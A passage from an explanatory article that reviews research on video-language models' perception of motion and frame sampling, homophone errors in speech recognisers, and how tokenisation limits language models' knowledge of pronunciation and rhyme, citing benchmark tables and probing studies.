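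| 16 | 100% | 100% |

Repeated movements add another problem, aliasing in time instead of space. If someone nods exactly once a second and the software takes one frame a second, the head is in the same position in every frame and seems still.

### Compressing them into tokens

Sampling more frames produces more tokens, and a language model can process only a limited number, so developers merge neighbouring frames. Qwen2-VL joins pairs of frames before encoding them, while most other designs encode each frame separately and merge the results afterwards. Hong and colleagues proposed a third design, in which the encoder compares neighbouring frames in all its layers before a final step merges them.

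They tested these designs with the same number of tokens, enough for four uncompressed frames. A model that used four frames got 47.6% of MotionBench's questions right. With 16 frames compressed to a quarter of their original tokens, the new design got 51.0% right, but one of the older designs got only 44.3%. So the extra frames helped only when the compression kept what was useful in them.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second* with F-16, a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights) that reads 16 frames a second for up to 110 seconds. For each patch of the picture, it joins the vectors from all 16 frames end to end, and a small network reduces them to one vector of the size the language model accepts. Max-pooling then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one. One second of video ends up with as many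 tokens as a single frame would.

At the start of training, the small network does little more than average the 16 frames. Like a long exposure, averaging blurs fast movement. It also ignores order, so a one-second clip of a door opening has the same average as the clip played backwards. Training has to move the network away from averaging.

It can do so only if the differences between frames survive until then. In an example by Li and colleagues, the vectors of a frame and of the fourth frame after it had a similarity of 0.59, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Max-pooling raised this to 0.88, although the players had moved a good deal. When the team put the pooling step before the small network instead of after it, accuracy on Video-MME, a general video test, fell from 65.0% to 60.8%. A version that used one frame a second scored 62.3% with the same early pooling, so the 15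 extra frames a second had lowered accuracy.

### What more frames achieve

The sports tests of F-16 are the most direct evidence that models miss events between frames. Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on one frame per second and another on 16 frames per second, then trained both further on the same sports videos.

| Sport | Task | 1 frame per second | 16 frames per second | Gain |
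|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | Answer questions about the routine | 48.5% | 64.1% | 15.6 points |
| Diving | Identify take-off, somersault, twist and flight | 76.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 points |
| Basketball | Decide whether the ball went in | 87.1 (F1) | 92.9 (F1) | 5.8 points |
| Football | Count the passes in ten seconds | 55.4% | 57.7% | 2.3 points |

F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed baskets and false alarms. A twist may be over within a second and leave no trace, so a model that didn't see it can only guess. Li and colleagues point out that after a shot, the players' behaviour and the scoreboard can still reveal the result, which probably explains why basketball gained less. The faster version also has a larger compression network, which may account for some of its lead. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both versions at basketball and football, but they had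 no extra training on these sports, so their scores aren't evidence about frame rate. The results include no human scores.

On more varied videos, the benefit of a high frame rate is small. MotionBench has 8,052 questions about 5,385 videos, most of them shorter than ten seconds. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o got 33% from the text of the questions alone. The best existing model in the original tests, Qwen2-VL-72B, reached 58% with one frame a second. F-16 scored 54.5% with 16 frames a second, only 2.5 points more than Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of similar size that takes at most two frames a second.

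Models did best on questions about which object was involved in a movement (62% to 76%). A single frame is often enough to answer these questions. The models scored between 22% and 39% on counting repetitions. Hong and colleagues describe a clip in which a man's hand slides down the side of a car. Most models answered that he was tapping it, which is a reasonable guess from any one frame.

MotionBench's main results don't include a human score either, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error people would share. But missing frames can't explain all of it. In the shortest clips, of up to four seconds, there were 11% to 14% of questions that no model answered correctly, even though one model accepted 64 frames, or 16 a second for a four-second clip.

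### A shape made only of movement

Perhaps the models receive enough frames but have no representation of movement. To test this, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every single frame looks like random black and white dots. Each video hides a word, an object or a moving scene. To hide a word, a program makes two patterns of random dots, N₁ and N₂, and slides them in opposite directions at speed v. At time t, the pixel at column x and row y shows

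- N₁(x, y + vt) if it lies inside the letters
- N₂(x, y − vt) if it lies outside them

People group dots that move together, so they see the letters as soon as the video plays. When it stops, the letters vanish.

Six people identified 98% of the contents on average. Every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. The answers were free text, so there is no exact chance rate, but a random guess would almost never be right.

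Upadhyay and colleagues then varied the frame rate of 120 of the videos and tested three people and four models (GPT-4o and three small Qwen models) on them.

| Frames per second | People | Each of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% |

The models didn't improve along with the people, which suggests that sparse sampling isn't the only obstacle. Two models trained on 400 such videos still scored 0% on new ones, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, though 400 is a small number for learning a new skill.

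The information was there to find. An ordinary optical-flow program, which estimates how far each part of the picture has moved between two frames, could trace the edges of the hidden shapes. With these edges drawn onto the frames, GPT-4o scored 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%. The models could recognise a shape once another program had turned the movement into a drawing. (For the moving scenes the outlines were too fragmented, and neither model got above 4%.)

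A tennis ball is visible in individual frames, so a model can find it in two of them and compare the positions without grouping pixels by their movement. SpookyBench rules out this method because its shapes can't be seen in any single frame. A model that scores 0% on it may therefore still be able to tell which way a ball went. The human scores don't apply to ordinary video either. People needed about 20 frames a second to see the hidden shapes, but they can follow a football match at a much lower frame rate because they recognise the players in each frame.

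The size of the dots may also have put the models at a disadvantage. They are only one to three pixels wide in a 960 by 540 frame, so any software that shrinks the frames before encoding them will average neighbouring dots into grey.

### Camera movement

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) presents REVEAL, a set of tests that avoids the problem with dots. In one test, a program moves or enlarges an ordinary-looking still picture as a camera would, and the model has to choose among six answers: pan left, pan right, tilt up, tilt down, zoom in or zoom out. People got 98% right on a sample of 50 clips, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

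| Model | Correct | Difference from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | +7.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3% | +4.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | +3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18.0% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.0% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.3% | −1.4 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 14.3% | −2.4 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 13.7% | −3.0 points |

A pan that continues through the clip can't fall entirely between two frames, and the open models received 64 frames, so too few frames is a poor explanation here. Sethuraman T V and colleagues read the scores below 16.7% as a sign of a bias towards wrong answers, which seems too strong. The whole camera test has 500 clips, some of them for a separate task about changing lanes, so a guessing model's score would typically vary by about 2 points.

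These scores seem inconsistent with results on MotionBench, where Qwen2-VL-72B answered 63% of the questions about camera movement correctly. Real footage contains more clues, such as new objects coming into view, and GPT-4o got 36% of those questions right without any video. The models may be using such clues instead of the movement itself.

A second REVEAL test covers most of each frame in black and shows different strips in turn, so that a viewer has to combine several frames to see the scene. People still correctly answered 97% of the questions about the order of events that they could answer on the original video. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% to 8% correct, although it received 24 frames a second. To check whether the striped videos were hard simply because they looked strange, the team cut pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or side by side in a single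 frame. Gemini did much better when it didn't have to combine the quarters over time, getting 76% right when they were side by side and 40% when they came one after another, while people got 96% and 84%.

Sethuraman T V and colleagues used linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where the information is lost. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. If it can predict a fact from those vectors, they contain that fact in an accessible form.

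| What the probe had to tell | Chance | Image encoder | Early layers of the language model | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera movement, four kinds | 25% | 39.3% | 32–37% | 32–37% |
| Video running forwards or backwards | 50% | 73.1% | 66–68% | 51–53% |

The encoder passed on only a faint trace of camera movement. One reason may be its first layer, which merges each pair of frames with almost identical weights and so comes close to averaging them. The direction of time had a different fate. It was readable in the encoder's output and in the early layers of the language model, but had nearly vanished by the late layers, where the answer takes shape. This fits the way the tested models described a candle that grows back in a reversed video: they reported that it melted. (The probe on the encoder and the probes on the language model read different kinds of vectors, so the fall within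 the language model is the more reliable comparison.)

This model therefore represents some kinds of change but fails to use those representations, so it is too sweeping to say that it has no representation of movement. Nobody outside Google can run such probes on Gemini, and its errors may have other causes.

### Training a model to use the change

If a model already has the information but doesn't use it, different training might help without extra frames. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tried this with V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder trained without captions to predict hidden parts of videos. Its models take 32 frames per video, which the encoder and a compression step turn into 1,024 tokens.

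Ordinary training leaves movement unused because a model can often guess the action from the scene. Given a caption such as "a man opens a rice cooker", training rewards the model for recognising the man and the cooker, and people in such scenes are usually opening something. The researchers therefore added clips in which the scene alone doesn't reveal the answer. For example, a program plays the rice cooker clip backwards, which changes the correct answer from "opening" to "closing". Other clips are mirrored, sped up, slowed down, cut short or joined together. The 14 constructions of this kind supply about 6% of the training examples.

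A little algebra explains why this should work. Let z be the encoder's vectors for a clip and z′ those for the altered copy, and split them into what they share and what differs:

c = (z + z′) / 2 and d = (z − z′) / 2

Then z = c + d and z′ = c − d. Suppose the model adds up weighted features to get a score, and answers "opening" if the score is positive. If the kitchen scene (c) contributes 3 and the movement (d) contributes 1, the original scores 4 and the reversed copy 2. The model answers "opening" both times and is wrong once. It gets both right only if the movement counts for more than the scene, so training on both versions pushes the contribution of c towards zero. (For most clips, the training set doesn't contain both versions. The program instead balances the answers, so that on average a scene doesn't favour one of them.)

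A test with 540 questions about speed shows the effect. Each question has three possible answers, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. Both columns show results for a partly trained model with about two billion parameters.

| | Captions and ordinary questions only | With altered clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's vectors | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe on the compressed tokens | 83.5% | 91.2% |
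| The model's own answers | 33.7% | 92.8% |

In both models, information about speed remained after encoding and compression, but only the second model used it. The choice of encoder also affected the results. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with SigLIP, an encoder that learned from pictures and captions and processes each frame separately. Even after training on the altered clips, the model with SigLIP scored only 55.7% on these questions, compared with 98.7% with V-JEPA.

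The V-JEPA-LM models averaged 94.5% to 96.3% accuracy on six sets of motion questions kept out of training, while other open models averaged 43.5% to 55.5%. Chance was again 33.3%. Two of the V-JEPA-LM models fell to about 38% when shown the middle frame repeated instead of the video, so they relied on movement.

The gap between 95% and 55% overstates the advance, however, because the tests are very close to the training. The same program generated both, with the same wording and lists of options. Each test set changes one thing, such as the source of the videos or the speed ratio (1.6, 2.5 or 4 to 1, where training used equal speeds, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1). The V-JEPA-LM models were trained on this kind of question with many thousands of clips, while the other models were not. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained without the altered clips, which scored 64.3%. The improvement is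 still large, at about 31 points. In an extra test, each clip played twice in a row at different speeds, a format absent from the speed training. The V-JEPA-LM models scored 92.5% to 99.2% on it, and other open models scored 19.4% to 51.9%.

The advantage is smaller and less consistent on tests that other researchers wrote. On TOMATO, a test of reasoning about movement, the version with four billion parameters scored 53.5%, while the best open model of that size scored 36.5%. Kim and colleagues asked natural questions about both a video and its reversed copy. The same version answered both correctly 47.7% of the time, compared with at most 35.4% for open models of its size. On MotionBench, the best V-JEPA-LM models scored 59.1%, lower than the 62.9% that Qwen3-VL-8B scored with the same number of frames.

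Kim and colleagues' main comparison covers 11 benchmarks, but not SpookyBench or REVEAL. The encoder might not solve the moving-dot tests, because when Upadhyay and colleagues trained a classifier on the earlier V-JEPA 2 to detect whether a clip contained a hidden shape, it never did better than chance. However, the classifier also did no better than chance on its training clips, so the training or the size of the dots could also explain the failure.

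Better training also can't recover an event that no selected frame contains. With 32 frames spread evenly over a ten-second clip, the goalkeeper's 0.4-second touch always appears in at least one frame, but has only a 28% chance of appearing in two. With 32 frames spread over five minutes, it has about a 4% chance of appearing at all.

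## Homophones in speech recognition

A speech recogniser can receive the whole signal and still write "sale" for "sail", because the two words sound the same. It has to choose between them using something other than sound.

### Frequency against context

Bayes' rule, introduced earlier for a word and its sound, can include the context too:

P(word | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | context)

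The context is everything else the recogniser can use, such as the rest of the sentence or the earlier conversation. (The formula assumes that the context doesn't change how a speaker pronounces the word.) The last factor combines how common the word is in general with how well it fits this context. Dividing the formula for "sail" by the formula for "sale" therefore gives the odds of "sail" as a product of three ratios:

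[P(sound | sail) / P(sound | sale)] × [P(sail) / P(sale)] × [P(context | sail) / P(context | sale)]

For perfect homophones the first ratio is 1, so the sound does not affect the odds. Suppose "sale" is 20 times as common as "sail", which makes the second ratio 1/20. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the context favours "sail" tenfold, the odds of "sail" are 10/20. Its probability is then a third, so a recogniser that always picks the most probable word writes "sale". If the context favours "sail" fiftyfold, the odds are 50/20, its probability is about 71%, and the recogniser writes "sail".

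Writing "sale" in the tenfold case may be the best policy. If the numbers match real speech, two out of three sentences with that much context contain "sale", so no other choice makes fewer errors. But all of those errors affect people who said "sail". The recogniser makes avoidable errors if its word frequencies don't fit the speaker (at a sailing club, "sail" may well be the more common word) or if it doesn't use context that a person would have used.

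### Do homophones really sound the same?

The first ratio is exactly 1 only if speakers pronounce both words identically, and they don't quite do so. In *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,000 spoken words from American television news, with 200 recordings of each word in 35 homophone pairs such as "wait" and "weight". They stretched or compressed every spectrogram to 50 time steps with 21 frequency bands each, then trained a linear classifier for each pair to tell the two words apart. All 35 classifiers did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

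Homophones differ partly in length because speakers tend to shorten the more frequent word of a pair. A classifier given only the duration was right 58.1% of the time on average. When Tseng and colleagues removed duration from the spectrograms, the classifiers still got 62.5% right. Homophones can also differ in other ways. For example, the vowel of "wait" starts later than that of "weight", and the "s" of "sun" has more high-frequency energy than the "s" of "son".

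So the sound doesn't cancel completely, but it provides only weak evidence. A classifier that is right 62.5% of the time multiplies the odds by about 0.625/0.375, or 1.7. In the example with tenfold context, a factor of 1.7 in favour of "sail" raises its odds from 0.5 to 0.83, so "sale" is still more likely. The sound would change the result only when frequency and context had already made the two words similarly likely.

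A recogniser trained on far more speech might extract more information than a linear classifier can from 400 recordings. But some of the measured difference may come from the sounds of neighbouring words, which make "weight" before "loss" end differently from "wait" before "for". The statistical controls covered duration, speaking rate and pauses, but not neighbouring sounds. Tseng and colleagues did not test recognisers or listeners, but they predict that people can't tell such words apart by ear alone.

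### Common and uncommon words in Mandarin

Mandarin is a good test of the role of word frequency, because each character stands for one syllable and many characters share the same one. In *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 85,706 homophones in about 126 hours of recordings from two public collections. They divided the homophones into common and uncommon words and calculated the character error rate for those words only. They also added a step that tries to correct the finished transcript.

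| Recogniser | Common words | Common words, corrected | Uncommon words | Uncommon words, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-v3 | 6.43% | 5.07% | 24.74% | 20.39% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.19% | 3.42% | 13.56% | 12.85% |

Before correction, the error rate was about four times as high on uncommon words as on common ones for Whisper-v3, and six times as high for Qwen3-ASR. Qwen3-ASR is much more accurate on both, so a better recogniser makes fewer errors on uncommon words but still gets them wrong far more often than common ones.

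The probability account predicts this pattern, but the study can't show that homophony alone produces it. Rare words are harder to recognise anyway because they appear less often in training, and Jin and colleagues give no figures for uncommon words without homophones. Their error rate also counts every wrong character in the word, including plain mishearings. Some of Qwen3-ASR's remaining errors are hardly errors, such as confusing 部份 and 部分, two ways of writing the word for "part".

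### How correction adds errors

The correction step starts from the transcript. A program splits it into words, compares them with a frequency dictionary and marks up to three suspicious places. A language model then proposes two alternatives, mostly words with the same or a similar sound. A second language model, MacBERT, scores each version of the sentence by hiding one character at a time and predicting it from the others:

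S(x) = (1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all the other characters)

Here N is the number of characters in the sentence x, and a high score means that each character is easy to guess from the rest. The program keeps the original unless an alternative scores sufficiently higher.

The score does not include how the words sound. This makes no difference when two words sound identical, but when they only sound similar, the score ignores evidence that the recogniser had already used. The score also favours what people usually say over what this speaker said. The result is overcorrection, in which the program replaces a correct word with a wrong one.

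A little algebra shows why overcorrection harmed Qwen3-ASR and not Whisper-v3. Let e be the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, r the share of those errors that the correction step repairs, and b the share of correct words that it spoils. The new error rate is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × b

so the step helps only if e × r is larger than (1 − e) × b. On common words, Qwen3-ASR starts with an error rate of 2.19%, and the step repaired just 2.79% of the wrong words. To break even, it could have spoiled no more than about one correct word in 1,600. The published rates imply that it spoiled roughly one in 75. On uncommon words there was more to repair, so it could have afforded to spoil one in 70, and it spoiled about one in 170. (These are estimates, because they combine error rates for characters with repair rates for words.)

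Common words make up 88% of the homophones in the test, so the damage to them outweighs the gain. By the same rough arithmetic, Qwen3-ASR's overall error rate rose from 3.60% to about 4.6%, while Whisper-v3's fell from about 8.7% to 7.0%. The simpler approach of giving a speech model a general instruction about homophones didn't help either, with an overall error rate of 3.70%.

*Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with a different corrector, GPT-4. By almost every measure, GPT-4's corrections did not improve Whisper's transcripts on average. They did help when the researchers discarded every correction that had raised the word error rate, but this requires the correct transcript, which nobody has in ordinary use. A practical corrector needs some other sign of uncertainty in the recogniser's output, such as two candidate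 words with nearly equal probabilities.

### Wordplay that depends on the less likely word

Someone making a joke may choose an improbable word on purpose, and a strong prior towards probable words then makes a recognition error more likely. Jin and colleagues collected Mandarin wordplay from the internet and had a speech synthesiser read it aloud to create HumourPhone, a set of 80 clips totalling about five minutes. The joke word sounds exactly like the familiar one in some clips and slightly different in others, as when the English words "young poor" stand in for the Chinese name 杨浦 (Yangpu).

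Without special instructions, Qwen3-ASR recovered 40% of the uncommon characters in the jokes. It recovered 61% when they sounded slightly different from the familiar word, but only 31% when they sounded the same, probably because a slight difference gives the recogniser some evidence against the familiar word.

The team then gave instructions in Chinese that described typical forms of wordplay. This raised the overall share to 45% and lowered the error rate on the joke words from 15.2% to 13.9%. A basic instruction in English raised the error rate slightly, to 16.0%, and adding an example to the Chinese instructions did not improve the results further.

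These figures are only a first indication. With 80 clips, a gain of five percentage points may amount to a handful of characters. The researchers also based their guidelines partly on the same clips, so the guidelines may fit new jokes less well. A synthetic voice lacks the timing and emphasis a person uses to signal a joke. The jokes came from written sources, so a listener might miss some of them too, but no people took the test.

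If a recogniser replaces the words that make a joke work, a later step can't easily recover the joke. When GPT-5.5 classified clips as containing wordplay or not from the transcripts alone, it was right for 97% of Qwen3-ASR's transcripts and 76% of Whisper-v3's.

### Where the context enters

The formula treats context as a single factor, but a network has to obtain it from somewhere, and French spelling makes it possible to trace where. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so in "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") only "les" makes the plural audible. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 recordings of this kind to compare two designs of speech recogniser. Three sizes of Whisper had an encoder and a decoder, while two other models had only an encoder, which turns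 the sound directly into text.

The researchers removed the cue word, such as "les", in different ways and measured how far the probability of the correct next form fell. In the encoder-only models, replacing the cue with silence in the recording caused a large drop. In Whisper, this had little effect as long as the cue remained in the text the decoder had already produced. When they blanked out the cue in that text and left the recording intact, the probability fell sharply. Silencing the ambiguous word itself lowered the probability in both designs, so the method could detect the loss of sound that a model relied on.

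A second test supports this. The researchers trained linear probes to tell from the vectors for the ambiguous word whether it was singular or plural. In the encoder-only models, accuracy jumped in the middle layers, where the vectors also drew most heavily on the cue. In Whisper's encoder it rose only gradually. (The same test on Whisper's decoder proved little, since even an untrained decoder gave very high accuracy, probably because the written form of the word reveals the answer.)

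For this kind of agreement, then, Whisper draws its context mainly from its own transcript, so one error could cause another. If Whisper mishears "les" as the singular "le", it will probably also write the singular "livre", and the result will be grammatical. Mohebbi and colleagues used only recordings that all five models had transcribed correctly, so their results don't show how often this happens.

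In all the French experiment's sentences, the cue came before the ambiguous word. In English, the cue often comes after it. In "The sail was torn", Whisper has to output "sail" or "sale" before it outputs "torn". Its encoder has already processed the whole recording by then, so the sound of "torn" could still influence the choice. A decoder can also keep several unfinished transcripts and drop the worse ones later. The French experiment didn't test how well either method works.

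People make errors of this kind too. *Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Systems for Conversational Speech* (2022) reports a small test in which Apple's Siri transcribed 30 French sentences containing "leur" or "leurs", which sound alike. Siri got 10 right and confused the two forms in 17. The human score was 25 out of 30, but people had an advantage because they knew they had to choose between "leur" and "leurs". Siri has also changed since then.

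Further training can change how much a model relies on sound rather than context. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Whisper large-v3, each on 46 or 47 hours of telephone calls to one of two Scottish organisations. On new calls to the same organisation, the word error rate fell from 33.6% to 24.0% for one version and from 22.2% to 17.3% for the other. But one version wrote "neutrally assured destruction" where the original Whisper had correctly written "mutually", and the other turned the name "Courtney" into "court name". These pairs are not homophones, but the errors suggest that the retrained versions gave more weight to sound and less to familiar phrases. The paper shows only selected examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

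### Error rates in English

There seems to be no published figure for how often current recognisers confuse homophones in everyday English. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) states that many everyday errors are confusions of homophones or of names mentioned for the first time, but it doesn't give a number. Torgbi and colleagues list "common homophone" as a type of error without counting it. Their example is "whiskey" for "whisky", which differ more in spelling than in meaning.

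The most detailed recent count of errors has no category for homophones. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems on English messages read by one speaker. They sorted wrong words into types such as names, numbers and "near-misses", which differ from the correct word by one or two letters. "Sale" for "sail" would count as a near-miss, but "write" for "right" would count as an ordinary wrong word, so the total number of homophone errors can't be worked out from these figures. In a quiet room with default settings, wrong words of all types made up between 2.1% and 5.8% of the text, so homophone errors must have been rarer than that for this speaker.

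The closest thing to an English homophone test uses artificial cases. In *HearInContext*, Gao, Tian and Suo (2026) synthesised sentences that make sense with either of two homophones, such as a request to add "flour" or "flower" to a shopping list. They gave the recogniser the same recording after different conversations. One might be about baking and another about choosing a rose as a gift, with neither using the word "flour" or "flower". In a further condition, the conversation included the correct word. The table shows how often the recogniser wrote the correct word in English.

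| Recogniser | No conversation | Conversation that fits the word | Conversation that names the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 43.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 44.0% | 73.7% | 90.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR-7B | 39.9% | 69.7% | 91.6% |
| Seed-ASR | 38.4% | 61.0% | 74.1% |

The low scores in the first column follow from the test's design. Almost every recording serves as the test for two different words, and one transcript can match only one of them. Without the conversation, even a flawless recogniser could score no more than about 50%. Qwen3-ASR's score of 44.0% means that it wrote one of the two candidates in roughly 89% of the recordings.

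The second column is more informative because a perfect score is possible when the conversation fits the intended word. Qwen3-ASR still missed the word in about a quarter of these cases. Some of the misses may come from recordings for which it would have written neither candidate. But it scored 17 points higher when the conversation named the word, so much of the shortfall must come from failing to use the conversation's meaning. It is unclear whether people would do better, because nobody tested them and a language model, rather than a person, checked whether the English conversations supported the intended word.

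Training can improve a model's use of context. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-ASR-1.7B further on 14,400 examples, most of them with a fitting conversation. The version with the most balanced results scored 85.1% in English when given such conversations. Training hardly changed its score without any conversation, which was 44.2%, so it had learned to use the context and not just to recognise the words. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings rose from 1.63% to 1.68%.

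Another version was trained without irrelevant conversations. It did best with relevant conversations, at 88.1%, but its score fell from 41.4% to 37.1% when the conversation was about something else. It had learned to rely on context even when the context was unrelated to the sentence, which is similar to the overcorrection in the Mandarin study.

Some developers already supply context automatically. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR uses the text it recently recognised in the same session when it transcribes the next stretch of sound. This should help when the topic shows which homophone was meant. It could also make an error persist, because if the model writes "sale" for "sail", the wrong word becomes part of the context the next time "sail" is spoken.

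### Training on phonemes first

A recogniser can also rely on its prior because it has not learned the sounds well enough. This happens when developers attach a language model to an audio encoder and have little transcribed speech to train the combination. The language model has already learned which words usually follow which, but has learned little about how they sound.

Magoshi and colleagues tried to close this gap with phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish words. They first trained the encoder to turn speech into phonemes. Separately, they trained the language model to turn phonemes into written characters, using two million sentences of Chinese news. This second task needs no recordings, because a program can work out the phonemes from the text. It also trains the model to choose between homophones, since the same phonemes fit several characters and only the rest of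 the sentence shows which is right. They then connected the two parts and trained the whole system on transcribed speech.

The table compares this with a system whose language model had no phoneme training. The homophone share is the percentage of wrongly substituted characters that are pronounced the same as the correct one.

| Transcribed Mandarin speech | Character error rate, without | Character error rate, with | Homophone share, without | Homophone share, with |
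|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 39.1% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| 50 hours | 11.2% | 5.7% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| Full training set | 6.5% | 4.1% | 49.7% | 54.1% |

With ten hours of speech, the system without phoneme training did much worse than a plain encoder with no language model, which got 19.9% of characters wrong. It tended to write fluent words that sounded nothing like the recording. In Bayes' rule terms, the factor for the sound was so poor that the output depended almost entirely on the prior.

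The homophone share may have risen mainly because phoneme training reduced the other errors. If nearly all the errors were substitutions, about 5 in every 100 characters were homophone errors before the training and 4 after, while the other errors fell from 34 to 7. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that phoneme training causes homophone errors, which remain even when the recogniser gets the sounds right.

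The share is also somewhat too high, because Magoshi and colleagues ignored tone when they compared pronunciations. They count 之 (zhī) written for 至 (zhì) as a homophone error, although a Mandarin speaker hears the difference. It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the phonemes, since the language model was trained on two million additional sentences and no comparison model was trained on the same text without phonemes.

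The results in other languages fit the idea that the method helps most where writing does not closely follow sound. In Japanese, which also has many homophones, phoneme training with ten hours of speech lowered the average character error rate from 20.8% to 11.7%. In Urdu, whose script follows the sounds more closely, the word error rate fell only from 29.3% to 28.4%. In Tatar, whose alphabet writes out all its vowels and consonants, it stayed at 41.6%. The programs that produced the phonemes for Urdu and Tatar may also have been less accurate, and much less text was available for training.

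## Written text and the sound of words

A language model that reads typed text receives a number for each token and no sound. If "sail" is number 31,482 and "sale" is number 6,120 (both numbers are invented), the model cannot tell from the numbers alone that the words sound alike.

The model can learn that "sail" and "sale" sound alike only from its training text. Dictionaries print pronunciations, poets rhyme "sail" with "pale", and people type "sale" when they mean "sail". Spelling is a clue too, but the model doesn't receive the letters inside a token, so it has to learn how "sail" is spelled from the training text as well.

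### Tokens and syllables

Tokenisers split words into pieces that are common in written text, and these pieces often don't match the spoken syllables. The tokeniser of Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical", whereas English speakers say "mu-si-cal".

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measured this mismatch with the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD). A word of n + 1 letters has n gaps between letters. Let bᵢ be 1 if the tokeniser cuts at gap i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ be the same for the syllables. Then

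STAD = (|b₁ − c₁| + |b₂ − c₂| + … + |bₙ − cₙ|) / n

"Musical" has six gaps between its letters. The syllables break at gaps 2 and 4 and the tokens at gap 3, so they disagree at three of the six gaps, giving a STAD of 0.5. Liao and Shi suspect that tokenisers are especially likely to split a word badly if it has relatives in many languages, because spellings such as "musikal" and "muzikal" make the letter patterns less regular. Badly split words did have more such relatives for every tokeniser they checked.

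To test whether the cuts matter, they trained linear probes to predict a word's syllable count and its phonemes from a model's internal vectors. They compared 1,000 words with a STAD of 0 (aligned) to 1,000 words with a STAD above 0.25 (misaligned). The table gives the best R² from six sampled layers, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average.

| Model | Syllables, aligned | Syllables, misaligned | Phonemes, aligned | Phonemes, misaligned |
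|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.626 | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| GPT-2 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.232 | 0.148 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.913 | 0.806 | 0.314 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.387 | 0.349 |

The large gap for syllables is weak evidence because an aligned word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can succeed by counting tokens. BERT's 0.999 comes from the input vectors, before any layer has processed them. Such a vector holds little more than the last token and its position, and the position reveals the number of tokens.

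Phonemes are a fairer test, and there the advantage of aligned words is small for Llama 3.1 and absent for Mistral. (All the phoneme scores are low, partly because the probe treats phonemes as points on a numbered scale. Liao and Shi accept that this is a crude fit, and chose it to keep the probe simple.)

They also tested rhyme, with 200 rhyming pairs such as "night" and "kite" and 200 that don't rhyme. Putting a slash between the letters forces the tokeniser to treat each letter separately. This raised the best probe accuracy from 66.2% to 79.1% for GPT-2 and from 79.8% to 85.1% for Llama 3.1. ByT5-base, a much smaller model that always reads text byte by byte, reached 81.0% without slashes.

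Guessing would give 50%, but that baseline is probably too low. A probe on Llama 3.1's input vectors got 72.5% right using only the last token's vector, which contains nothing about the first word of the pair. Nobody can judge a rhyme from one word, so the pairs seem to contain other clues. The benefit of the slashes is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all six models tested, though it was small for Mistral.

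When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether two words rhyme, the slashes did not reliably improve the answers, even though the vectors contained more information about the rhyme.

### Teaching a model to write the sound down

A tokeniser that splits words into syllables would address the problem directly, but replacing the tokeniser of a finished model is a major undertaking. Liao and Shi instead trained Llama 3.1-8B further on 1,200 questions about rhymes, syllables and pronunciation. Each example answer starts with the word in the International Phonetic Alphabet, followed by reasoning based on that transcription. For example, "cat" is written as /kæt/ and "hat" as /hæt/, and then their shared ending is identified.

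To limit the loss of other skills, they mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations, each with phonetic spellings added for up to two words. The retrained model improved on all three tasks, but its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on 12 subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test. These losses are small, since repeated runs typically varied by about half a point.

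After this training, the model writes out the pronunciation before it answers, which turns a question about sound into a question about text. The tokens for "musical" do not change.

### Knowing a pronunciation and using it

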